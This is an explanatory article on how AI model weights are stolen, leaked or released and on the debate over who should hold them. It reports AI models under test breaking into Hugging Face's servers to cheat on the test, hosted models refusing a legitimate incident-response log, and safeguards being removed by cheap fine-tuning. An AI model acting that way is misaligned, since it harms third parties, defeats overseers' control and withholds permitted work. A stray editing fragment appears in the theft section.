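# Misuse of stolen, leaked and openly released AI model weights, and why inspecting the weights does not prevent it

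## What model weights are and how others come to hold them

An AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a short program that does arithmetic with them. Each weight sets how strongly one step of the calculation affects the next, and together the weights store what the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, alter it and pass it on without its developer's knowledge. As models have become more capable, people have come to disagree about who should hold the weights of the best ones, because abilities that help a programmer or a biologist could also help a criminal.

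### A file that anyone can copy

Developers start with arbitrary weights and train the model on text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the training program compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training a large model takes trillions of tokens. Running the finished model takes much less computation, because the computer goes through the arithmetic once for each token of the answer and does not change the weights.

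The result is a file that can fit on an ordinary external hard drive. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. *LLeMpower* (2024), a study of who can afford to build and run language models, estimated that running a model of this size takes five graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) and costs about $180 a day at the rental prices of the time.

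Training a model costs far more than running a copy of it. According to *Collaborative Hardware and Software Design in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), Meta's Llama 2 took over 184,000 GPU hours to train in its version with 7 billion weights, and over 1,720,000 hours in its version with 70 billion. At the $1.50 per GPU hour that *LLeMpower* assumed, training the larger version would cost about $2.6 million. Its weights fit into the memory of two GPUs, which would cost $72 a day, so the same money would pay for running one copy for nearly a century. The comparison is rough, because two GPUs serve only a few users and the training figure leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. Today's leading models cost much more to train, hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts.

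A person who obtains the weights avoids that expense. Adapting the model through fine-tuning, or further training, is also comparatively cheap because it needs less data and fewer steps. However, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest downloadable models still require substantial computing power and expertise, and they expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, jointly produced the framework.

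### Hosted and open-weight models

Most people who use AI never handle weights. They use a hosted model, which runs on machines that the developer or a cloud provider controls, and they reach it through a website, an app or software that sends requests over the internet. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The press often calls such models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues note that most developers publish the weights without the training code or data, and some, like Meta, attach restrictive licenses. Other arrangements fall between hosted and open-weight, such as when a developer lets customers fine-tune a hosted model but keeps the weights on its own machines.

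The choice between the two determines which safeguards a developer can keep in force. Some safeguards are trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Others, such as input and output filters, monitoring, and rules about who may have an account, work only where the developer or provider runs the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists the powers that a developer has over a hosted model but loses once the weights are released, and Tse and colleagues give a similar list.

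| Power | Hosted model | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| See how people use it | Yes, since requests pass through the provider's machines | No, since copies run elsewhere |
| Filter requests and answers | Yes, and the provider can change the filters at any time | Only if the person running the copy keeps the filters on |
| Ban a user | Yes, by closing the account | No |
| Patch a flaw | Yes, for all users at once | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies still work |
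| Withdraw the model | Yes, by shutting it down | No, although websites can take down their copies |

A hosted provider can also mark the model's text or images as AI-made. Tse and colleagues warn that people who run their own copy can leave these marks out or remove them. The provider's powers have limits, since users can open new accounts and find ways around filters. Losing those powers can also have benefits. For example, a hospital may run a model on its own computers so that no outside company sees its patients' records.

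### Theft, leak, release and distillation

Weights reach other people in three ways. A thief may take them from the developer or from a company that stores them. Someone with permission to hold a copy may leak it. Or the developer may release the weights on purpose.

text is avoided entirely.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights, though they considered the weights of closed models an attractive target for anyone from amateur hackers to governments. A break-in at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, comes closer to such a case. In November 2026 the company disclosed that the break-in, early the previous month, had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks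 AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). In *警惕AI資安風險*, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) specified that the intruders had gained access to incomplete model weights, and added that the company had at first reported no sign of access to customers' models. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group. Unfinished customer models are less valuable to a thief than the weights of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time. Still, the break-in exposed weights held by a supplier, outside their owners' systems, and a month passed before the company confirmed it.

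A leak, unlike a theft, comes from someone the developer had already given access to the weights. Defenses against intruders do little to stop such a person, and each additional person the developer approves could also pass the weights on.

Distillation gives people some of a model's abilities without its weights. They send the model many questions, collect the answers and train another model on them. The new model has different weights and is usually less capable than the original, and they still have to pay to train it. Distillation works on hosted models because it needs only the answers that any customer receives, so securing the weights does not stop it, though limits on use may.

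### The LLaMA leak of 2023

On February 24, 2023, Meta, the parent company of Facebook, announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said it was sharing them because few researchers had the computing resources to work with large models, which held back efforts to reduce bias, toxic output and misinformation. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for access. To "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", Meta decided on applications case by case and licensed the models only for noncommercial use. But successful applicants received copies of the weights to keep on their own machines.

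The arrangement lasted a week. On March 3 a torrent of the models appeared on the message board 4chan, according to Future Timeline's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Torrents spread files between downloaders, so there is no central server to shut down. Al-Sibai inferred in *Facebook’s Powerful ChatGPT Competitor Leaks on 4Chan* that the source was most likely someone with early access. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model then open to the public, and reported that someone had proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

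Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta also sent GitHub a copyright takedown request, and one user's copy went offline. By then people were adapting the models to run on modest hardware. One user ran the largest version on a single GPU, and the computer scientist Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA*. A software engineer turned the 13-billion-parameter version into a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech. The engineer said this copy was downloaded legitimately. If so, Meta's screening would not have prevented that use even without a leak.

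Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up with the worst outcome, a model still relatively closed to the public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". Fortune (2023) described a debate between researchers who wanted outsiders to examine models for flaws and others who feared that bad actors would manipulate them. In a June letter, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put the word "leak" in quotation marks because they thought Meta should have known that the models would spread (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers the company had approved, and whether it had considered letting them use the models on its own servers instead. The senators also acknowledged that openness helps researchers find and fix vulnerabilities, and that closed models could entrench the largest firms.

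Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to comment on the letter, but VentureBeat reported that he reaffirmed the company's commitment to "an open science-based approach". On July 18, 2023, Meta released the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, free for research and commercial use. Meta wrote in *Meta and Microsoft Introduce the Next Generation of Llama* (2023) that it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model. It also argued that open release was safer because thousands of outside developers could test the models and find problems quickly. An acceptable use policy prohibited certain uses, but Meta could not monitor what people did with their own copies.

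Other developers followed, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. In August 2025 OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since 2019. By 2026 advanced open-weight models tended to trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

The LLaMA leak showed how quickly an application process can fail to control access once approved users hold the file. The abuse that people documented in the first months was mostly minor, such as offensive chatbots and automated conversations on a dating app. But LLaMA was a weak model by the standards of 2026, so its mild aftermath is little evidence of what would happen if a frontier model leaked now.

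### Why a release cannot be reversed

Meta's takedown request could remove a copy from one website but not the copies on people's own drives, and a copy of the weights works as well as the original, with no connection to the developer. Bengio and colleagues think such removals still help because they put off many casual users, but a motivated person can find a version uploaded elsewhere. If the model has a flaw, the developer can publish a corrected one, but companies that have built products on the old model may never switch, and a person who wants the flaw has reason to keep the old model.

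Tse and colleagues describe open release as one-way, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A developer who waits unnecessarily therefore loses time, but cannot undo a mistaken release. The model may also become more capable after its release. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly improve models with techniques applied after the initial training, and anyone who holds the weights can try such techniques on an old copy. Testing a model before release therefore cannot show everything it will be able to do once others have it.

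Theft and leaks are as irreversible as open release, and theft may be worse in one respect. A developer that releases a model can choose which one, test it first and warn others about its abilities, while a thief takes whatever is available and may tell nobody.

### Misuse and misalignment

One fear about AI is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. For example, after Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion, people used it to make pornographic fakes of real people, according to the U.S. Senate letter. Another fear is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, models it was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get information that would help them cheat on the test.

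Researchers can study a model's file, its internal activity and its behavior, and they may find dangerous knowledge or signs of unintended aims. But misuse does not require anything to be wrong with the model. A model that does exactly what its user asks will also do it for a fraudster, and examining the weights cannot show who will hold the next copy. Such threats are access-based, meaning that they depend on who can use the model, whatever its own aims.

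There are three broad views on who should hold the weights. The first is that developers should keep the weights of the most capable models closed, because no one can undo a release. The second is that developers should release them openly, because secrecy concentrates power and keeps outsiders from checking and improving the models. The third is that release should depend on conditions, as in the tiered approach of *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which would tie openness to demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular case. Neither of the first two views settles the matter because, as the *Singapore Consensus* notes, some models might enable acute misuse if their weights were open, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if their weights stayed closed. Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much inspection can reveal about what a model will do in other hands,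 whether safeguards survive once someone else can alter the weights, and how much models add to the chemical, biological and cyber threats that people already pose without them. People also disagree about whether developers can keep determined thieves out, and whether access controls and release policies reduce harm or only delay it.

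## The case for keeping the most capable weights closed

Few of the people who want to keep the best models' weights closed are against open release in general. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that openness had so far brought large net benefits to most software and AI development. But they expected some models of the near future to be so dangerous that they should not be released, "at least not initially".

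Proponents of keeping the most capable weights closed argue that some AI abilities could let even a few malicious users cause mass harm. Many safeguards work only while the developer holds the weights, and nobody can undo a mistaken release. They conclude that developers should withhold the weights of their most capable models and guard them against theft.

### Mass harm from a few users

Seger and colleagues focused on models that perform a broad range of mental tasks, often as well as people or better. They defined extreme risks as risks of significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, for example through biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. In 2023 they thought existing models had arguably not reached that point.

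Three years later, OpenAI reported an ability of this kind in one of its own models. *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model, Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level OpenAI had given to no earlier model. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Most people would use such a model for ordinary work. Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove a model's safeguards, and that the concern is about highly motivated attackers. The damage those few could do depends on how fast others can defend themselves. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the company that develops the Claude models, worries that defense could be much slower than attack. Capable models,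 he fears, may let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case. If so, a release that helped a million researchers and one such attacker could still do more harm than good. Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to determine whether the worry is justified.

### Safeguards that need the developer

OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that, together with Microsoft, it had detected and disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It could not have done so if the groups had been running their own copies. People also alter the models they download. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, the website Hugging Face offers thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed.

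Supporters of open release often point to open-source software, where anyone can study, modify and improve the code. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that the chipmaker Nvidia organized in July 2026, opens with this comparison. Seger and colleagues had argued in 2023 that the comparison would weaken as models improved. Publishing ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers. But flaws in a model take researchers more time and money to find, often have no simple fix, and may persist because researchers cannot make other people adopt a fix. Attackers who hold the weights can also disable safeguards and may be able to train in new dangerous abilities. Seger and colleagues were making a forecast and had no measurements to support it.

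One developer's release may also weaken another's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share. These weaknesses are harder to find through a hosted service, where the provider can watch for suspicious requests.

A common reply is that any single release adds little to the risk already posed by other models, the internet and other tools. Bengio and colleagues consider this added risk, known as marginal risk, a useful measure, but they warn that small increases can add up. If each developer compares its new model only with the last one anyone released, every step may look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendation, and they think the benefits of open weights may outweigh the risks for models not capable enough to be dangerous.

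### Structured access

A developer can let people use a model without releasing its weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the first full account of this middle way between secrecy and release. AI researchers were then debating which results to publish, a question Shevlane thought too narrow because a model is both information people can copy and a tool people can use. Structured access gives users the tool without enough information to make a modified version of it. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building.

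The approach relies on two sets of controls. Use controls, which can be software or procedures, determine who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients can vet its customers and turn away those who want it for diagnosis, without having to remove medical texts from the training data. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. They include keeping the weights and training code private, protecting servers against theft, and limiting the number of questions each user can ask, which makes distillation harder.

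Shevlane also considered whether developers could publish part of a model and hold back the rest, and concluded that there was "no sweet spot", because people either know too little to use the technology at all or know enough to use it however they like. Shevlane's example was DialoGPT, a chatbot whose developers at Microsoft worried about offensive output and released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online could run the full chatbot, while everyone else couldn't run it at all.

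OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early case of structured access. The company allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. It could change these rules later. Laboratories that make DNA to order similarly keep the equipment and have to screen customers' orders.

Under this arrangement, outside researchers cannot examine the weights on their own computers. Shevlane suggested that they could send the developer an analysis tool to run on the weights, and the developer could return the results. Developers could also let customers fine-tune a model without giving them a copy, as OpenAI has since done with GPT-5. Shevlane expected such services to recover some, but not all, of the advantages of open release. The services also cost money to run, which is a problem for university laboratories, so Shevlane proposed a central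 organization that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide on access.

Seger and colleagues later recommended giving researchers and auditors structured access, releasing models in stages, and letting the public have a say in developers' decisions. They acknowledged that these alternatives also have shortcomings.

### The value of waiting

Developers cannot undo an open release, so waiting while the risk is uncertain lets them still choose whether to release the weights. This can justify a delay even when the model is probably harmless.

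Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of enabling a disaster if its weights are open, and waiting a year would reveal the danger in time. Waiting would prevent the disaster in one case out of 100 and needlessly delay the model's benefits by a year in the other 99. On average, it is worthwhile if the disaster would be more than 99 times as bad as losing a year of those benefits. More generally, let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *q* the chance that waiting reveals the danger before release, *L* the harm if a dangerous model's weights become public, and *c* the loss from delaying a safe model. Waiting is better when *pqL* > (1 − *p*)*c*. Nobody knows these values well, and people who disagree about open weights often disagree about *p* or *c*.

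The formula also shows that waiting has no value by itself. If a year's wait reveals the danger only half the time, the disaster has to be 198 times as bad to justify the wait. If the year reveals nothing and nobody uses it to prepare, it only postpones the disaster. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) makes the same point about slowing AI development as a whole. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

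OpenAI's 2024 comment suggested that a developer that finds a severe risk in a model can warn the operators of critical infrastructure, or give them early access, before releasing the model widely. Security researchers do something similar when they keep quiet about a software flaw until the maker has had time to fix it. OpenAI expected today's most advanced abilities to spread widely eventually, so it was arguing for a delay to give others time to prepare. Seger and colleagues likewise thought that some withheld models might become safe to release once society was more resilient and safety methods had improved.

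Two of OpenAI's releases show how little can be lost by waiting. In 2019 the company released only a small version of GPT-2 at first, because it was unsure whether people would use the model for things like phishing emails. It published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. In July 2025 it postponed an open-weight model a few days before the planned launch, to test it further in "high-risk areas". The Decoder (2025) quoted OpenAI's research head, Aidan Clark, as saying "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model once it was out. The company released the model on August 5, about three weeks late. These cases are weak evidence about dangerous models, because OpenAI was eventually willing to release both.

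Waiting does more harm when people urgently need the model. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that models with advanced cyber abilities should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. A few weeks later it restricted Astra's strongest cyber abilities, and acknowledged that this would also block some legitimate security work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Structured access reduces this harm, because approved defenders can use a hosted model while the weights stay closed. It helps less with work that has to stay on an organization's own machines. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, says open models remain important for legitimate uses that include analyzing sensitive data and some regulated work.

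The argument also assumes that a decision to keep weights closed is easy to reverse. That may be true of a single model, but if a few companies become dominant while weights stay closed, releasing them later may not end that dominance. A developer that keeps its weights closed also gains time only until someone steals them or another developer releases a comparable model, which in 2026 tends to happen within months.

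### The charge of commercial interest

Developers that keep their weights closed can charge people to use the model. OpenAI said in 2020 that selling access to GPT-3 would help pay for its research, and that keeping control of the model would make it easier to respond to misuse. Both reasons favor keeping the most capable model closed, since it is usually also the most valuable, so outsiders cannot tell from the decision alone which reason mattered more.

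Many critics suspect that companies keep their most capable weights closed to make money. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warned of "digital feudalism" if companies cite speculative risks to keep their best models behind paywalls. It noted that Meta, long a champion of open models, had started to cite "novel safety concerns" as it considered keeping future ones closed.

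The dispute sharpened in July 2026, when Anthropic became the only frontier developer to decline to sign the Nvidia letter, which urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it, although Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed out that both still depend on selling access to closed models. In the headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Masnick added that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but thought that restrictions might favor large AI companies.

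Amodei denied that Anthropic wanted protection from competition. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, called those without dangerous abilities "a public good", and asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. This position is milder than demanding that the best weights stay closed, although Anthropic had released no open-weight models of its own. He added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

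A company's account of its own motives is weak evidence. Caution is stronger evidence when it costs a developer sales, as it may have when OpenAI restricted what Astra's customers could do. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at both companies consider some models too dangerous to release. A wish to protect sales does not explain that fear, because a company earns nothing from a model it never releases.

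A developer that profits from a closed model has little reason to look for the moment when it could safely release the weights. The profit motive does not change how dangerous the model would be in the wrong hands, but it matters for who should decide. Shevlane anticipated this objection and answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. Such rules would address part of the problem, but the Centre for Future Generations found that decisions to release weights still rest on each developer's judgment, with no shared standards. Shevlane also doubted that handing out copies spreads power evenly. Each person who downloads a model can use it but gains no say over how others use it, and those who already have power may benefit most. An employee, for instance, cannot turn a workplace surveillance system on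 the boss.

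## The case for releasing weights openly

Supporters of open release accept that some people will misuse open-weight models. They argue that restrictions make sense only if a release enables serious harm beyond what criminals can already cause, and that critics have rarely shown this. When weights are closed, outsiders cannot fully examine the models, and a company or government can cut users off. These drawbacks grow as people come to rely on AI.

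### How much harm a release adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure this added harm, or marginal risk. Their method, adapted from computer security, consists of six questions, answered separately for each threat. The table gives their answers for the use of AI to find software flaws automatically.

| Step | Question | Answer in early 2024 |
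|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states would search software for flaws to exploit |
| Existing risk | How great is the danger without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools, and one flaw is enough for them, while defenders must deal with all |
| Existing defenses | How do people protect themselves now? | They layer their protections, search their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws |
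| Evidence of added risk | What have open models changed? | No known case of malicious users succeeding this way; hosts of closed models may also fail to tell attackers from legitimate users |
| Ease of defense | Can defenders adapt? | Yes, because models help them too, and they have better access to their own systems |
| Assumptions | What does the answer depend on? | Defenders keep getting the best tools and use them, and better models do not dramatically favor attackers |

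From these answers Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the added risk was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. People could already make such fakes with photo-editing software, but open image models let someone fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and others could then use it with little skill. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop.

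The conclusion about software flaws is less certain in 2026, because the models that broke into Hugging Face that July exploited previously unknown flaws. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering its hosted models and engineers to the defenders of power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. It acknowledged that partners in an earlier project had found many flaws but that the risk had not yet fallen enough. The six questions therefore need revisiting as models improve.

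Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the questions in their framework and found six incomplete. They concluded that these studies do not by themselves show that open models add risk, not that the studies are wrong. The lack of evidence does not show that the risk is low, either. Much of the dispute is about the burden of proof, since supporters of open release want proof of harm before a restriction, while supporters of closed weights want proof of safety before a release. The framework cannot settle this, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not weigh benefits against risks and covers only threats that people have already thought of.

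### Outside scrutiny

Some research requires a model's weights, not just an account that lets researchers send questions to a hosted version. Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, so they need to see those calculations. Scientists who want to repeat an experiment need the same model, but companies regularly retire hosted ones. Safeguards can also interfere with research. Kapoor and colleagues mention a 2022 project that used models without safety filters because it simulated human behavior, including toxic speech.

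Open weights also let people check a developer's claims without its cooperation. A developer can give researchers some access to a closed model, but it then chooses who examines the model and may turn away a critic. Tse and colleagues add that security testers can attack an open model with the same tools a real attacker would use.

Researchers still can't learn everything about a model from its weights. They need the training data to tell whether the model has amplified a bias in it, or whether the model did well on a test because it had seen the questions before, and most developers keep that data private. Releasing the weights makes scrutiny possible, but someone must still have the time, money and computers to do it.

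### Control of data and competition

A bank or hospital that runs its own copy of a model can keep confidential records in-house and fine-tune the model on them. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt open models to their needs.

Anthropic introduced a system for businesses that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not store what customers send (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). This addresses the objection that hosts keep customers' data, but the data still pass through machines that the customer does not control, which may be a problem where regulations limit how an organization can transfer data.

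Open weights also let companies build products without paying to train a model or depending on one supplier. Kapoor and colleagues expected more competition among businesses that build on models, but little change in the concentrated markets for chips and computing power.

They also thought customized models would make applications more varied, so one flaw would be less likely to affect all of them. But Tse and colleagues warn that if many applications rest on a few open models, a flaw in one model spreads to all the applications built on it. Which effect is stronger depends on how many good open models people can choose from and how much they alter them.

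### Concentration of power

The developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do for its users. This control matters more as people use AI to find information, communicate and run businesses. Governments can also exercise it through the developer.

In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively barred everyone but US nationals from two of Anthropic's hosted models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). According to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the administration used export controls after receiving reports that people could get around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. People who worry about misuse may find it reassuring that a government could act so quickly, but a foreign company that relied on the models would have reason to want a copy that nobody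 could switch off.

Most countries could not easily train their own models if open ones were unavailable. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to a regional government in Brazil, cites a finding that only 30 countries have public cloud data centers with GPUs. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Gomes therefore sees open weights as one of the main ways for poorer countries to gain AI capacity. These countries can download smaller models that run on ordinary servers and adapt them to local needs.

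If the strongest models stay closed, a few companies and the governments that regulate them could gain an advantage that nobody else can check or match. Open weights would reduce this advantage but not remove it. Gomes notes that running someone else's model does not give a country the ability to train one. The country would still depend on a foreign developer for the next version, and that developer could stop releasing weights.

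### The open letter of July 2026

Twenty-five companies and organizations made many of these arguments in a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published on July 24, 2026. They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed later, and by August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories.

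They asked US policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also wanted the law to treat distillation as a generally legitimate technique, with targeted measures against unlawful copying from closed models. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) interpreted the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open weights.

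The signatories acknowledged that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argued that closed models are not inherently safe either, since they can be stolen and can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard would prevent restrictions based on speculation, but if harm is first demonstrated in a model whose weights are already public, a new rule can cover only later models.

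Many signatories also stand to gain from open weights. Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that wider use of open models could increase chip sales for companies like Nvidia, and that the letter appealed to American competitiveness without mentioning China. Financial interests do not refute the arguments of either the signatories or closed developers, but they make the number of signatures weak evidence.

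### How Hugging Face used an open model for defense

The signatories also argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Hugging Face had needed one earlier that month, when the models OpenAI was testing broke into its systems. Hugging Face did not yet know whose models they were, and it wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruder had done.

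Hugging Face's staff first sent the log to leading hosted models, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus.

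Hugging Face then used its own machines to run GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.AI had released in June. Staff used the model to reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days and that no credentials or attack data left its systems. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini.

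The case shows that safeguards on hosted models can block legitimate defenders during an attack, and that an open model was good enough to use instead. But one incident cannot show how often this happens, or whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. Few organizations have Hugging Face's experience in running large models, and its business depends on open ones. The attack does not show that closed models are safer, since OpenAI's models were closed. It also does not show that the usual safeguards on closed models fail, because OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals and turned off some protections for the test (OpenAI, 2026).

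Providers can also address such refusals by giving trusted defenders fuller access to hosted models, and Hugging Face itself wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on those models. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted defenders access to its models' cyber abilities. In October Anthropic expanded a similar program, in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for using Claude without its filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026). Such access might have made GLM 5.2 unnecessary. However, it helps only defenders approved before an attack, and they must still send sensitive logs to the provider. Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines.

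### The Open-Weight Paradox

Supporters of restrictions often point out that people can fine-tune an open model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Gomes replies that hosted models have the same weakness when their providers allow fine-tuning. In a 2024 study that Gomes cites, Qi and colleagues used fine-tuning to weaken the safeguards of both the open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo, the latter for less than 20 cents. Gomes concludes that limits on downloads address only one route to the problem and not its core, which is the ease of fine-tuning.

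Gomes also thinks that restrictions may push people toward suppliers nobody monitors. The evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted chips in 2024 and 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples show people evading restrictions, but not restrictions on model weights.

The comparison with hosted fine-tuning also leaves out what the host can do before and after training. The host can screen a customer's training data, test the altered model, filter requests and close accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted over about eight months, including cyberattacks, fraud and attempted biological misuse. Anthropic shared information with the authorities where it thought this appropriate. These cases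 show that a host can interrupt some misuse, although they do not show how much Anthropic missed and do not test fine-tuning in particular. The study by Qi and colleagues is therefore a better argument for strict checks on hosted fine-tuning than for leaving downloads unrestricted.

Gomes also wants oversight of open models and proposes building controls into AI chips. The chips would record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines and lose some of their abilities if they failed to check in with an authority. Older chips without these controls would stay in use for years. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power, so a system that records only large training runs would miss it. Gomes criticizes European rules for a similar gap, because they place a developer's duties only on people who modify a model substantially. Requiring chips to report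 to an authority would also take away some of their users' independence.

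## The case for releasing weights only under conditions

Like Gomes, supporters of conditional release want both open weights and oversight. They think developers should decide how to release each model after testing what it can do and considering how well society could cope with its misuse. They want the conditions to affect only models near the frontier in some dangerous ability. Developers would publish such a model later, give it to fewer people, or host it without sharing the weights.

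Two Chinese documents from late 2026 show how conditional release could work. Concordia AI and Z.AI published a framework in November, and DeepSeek published a policy on December 3. Z.AI and DeepSeek both release open-weight models, so developers of such models largely wrote these rules for themselves.

### Red lines, yellow lines and four dimensions

Tse and colleagues take their basic limits from a general framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework sets red lines, which are outcomes nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safety measures. The lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer a model or shut it down.

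To estimate how close a model comes to a red line, a developer considers four dimensions. Releasing the weights changes all of them.

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are open |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, for what purpose and under whose oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, and nobody sees all the uses |
| Threat source | The people, errors or faults that could cause harm | The developer cannot admit some users and exclude others |
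| Enabling capability | What the model can do without added safeguards | The relevant level is the most that a skilled group could get out of it by altering it |
| Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand the harm and recover | Defenders get the model too, and may use it to improve their protections |

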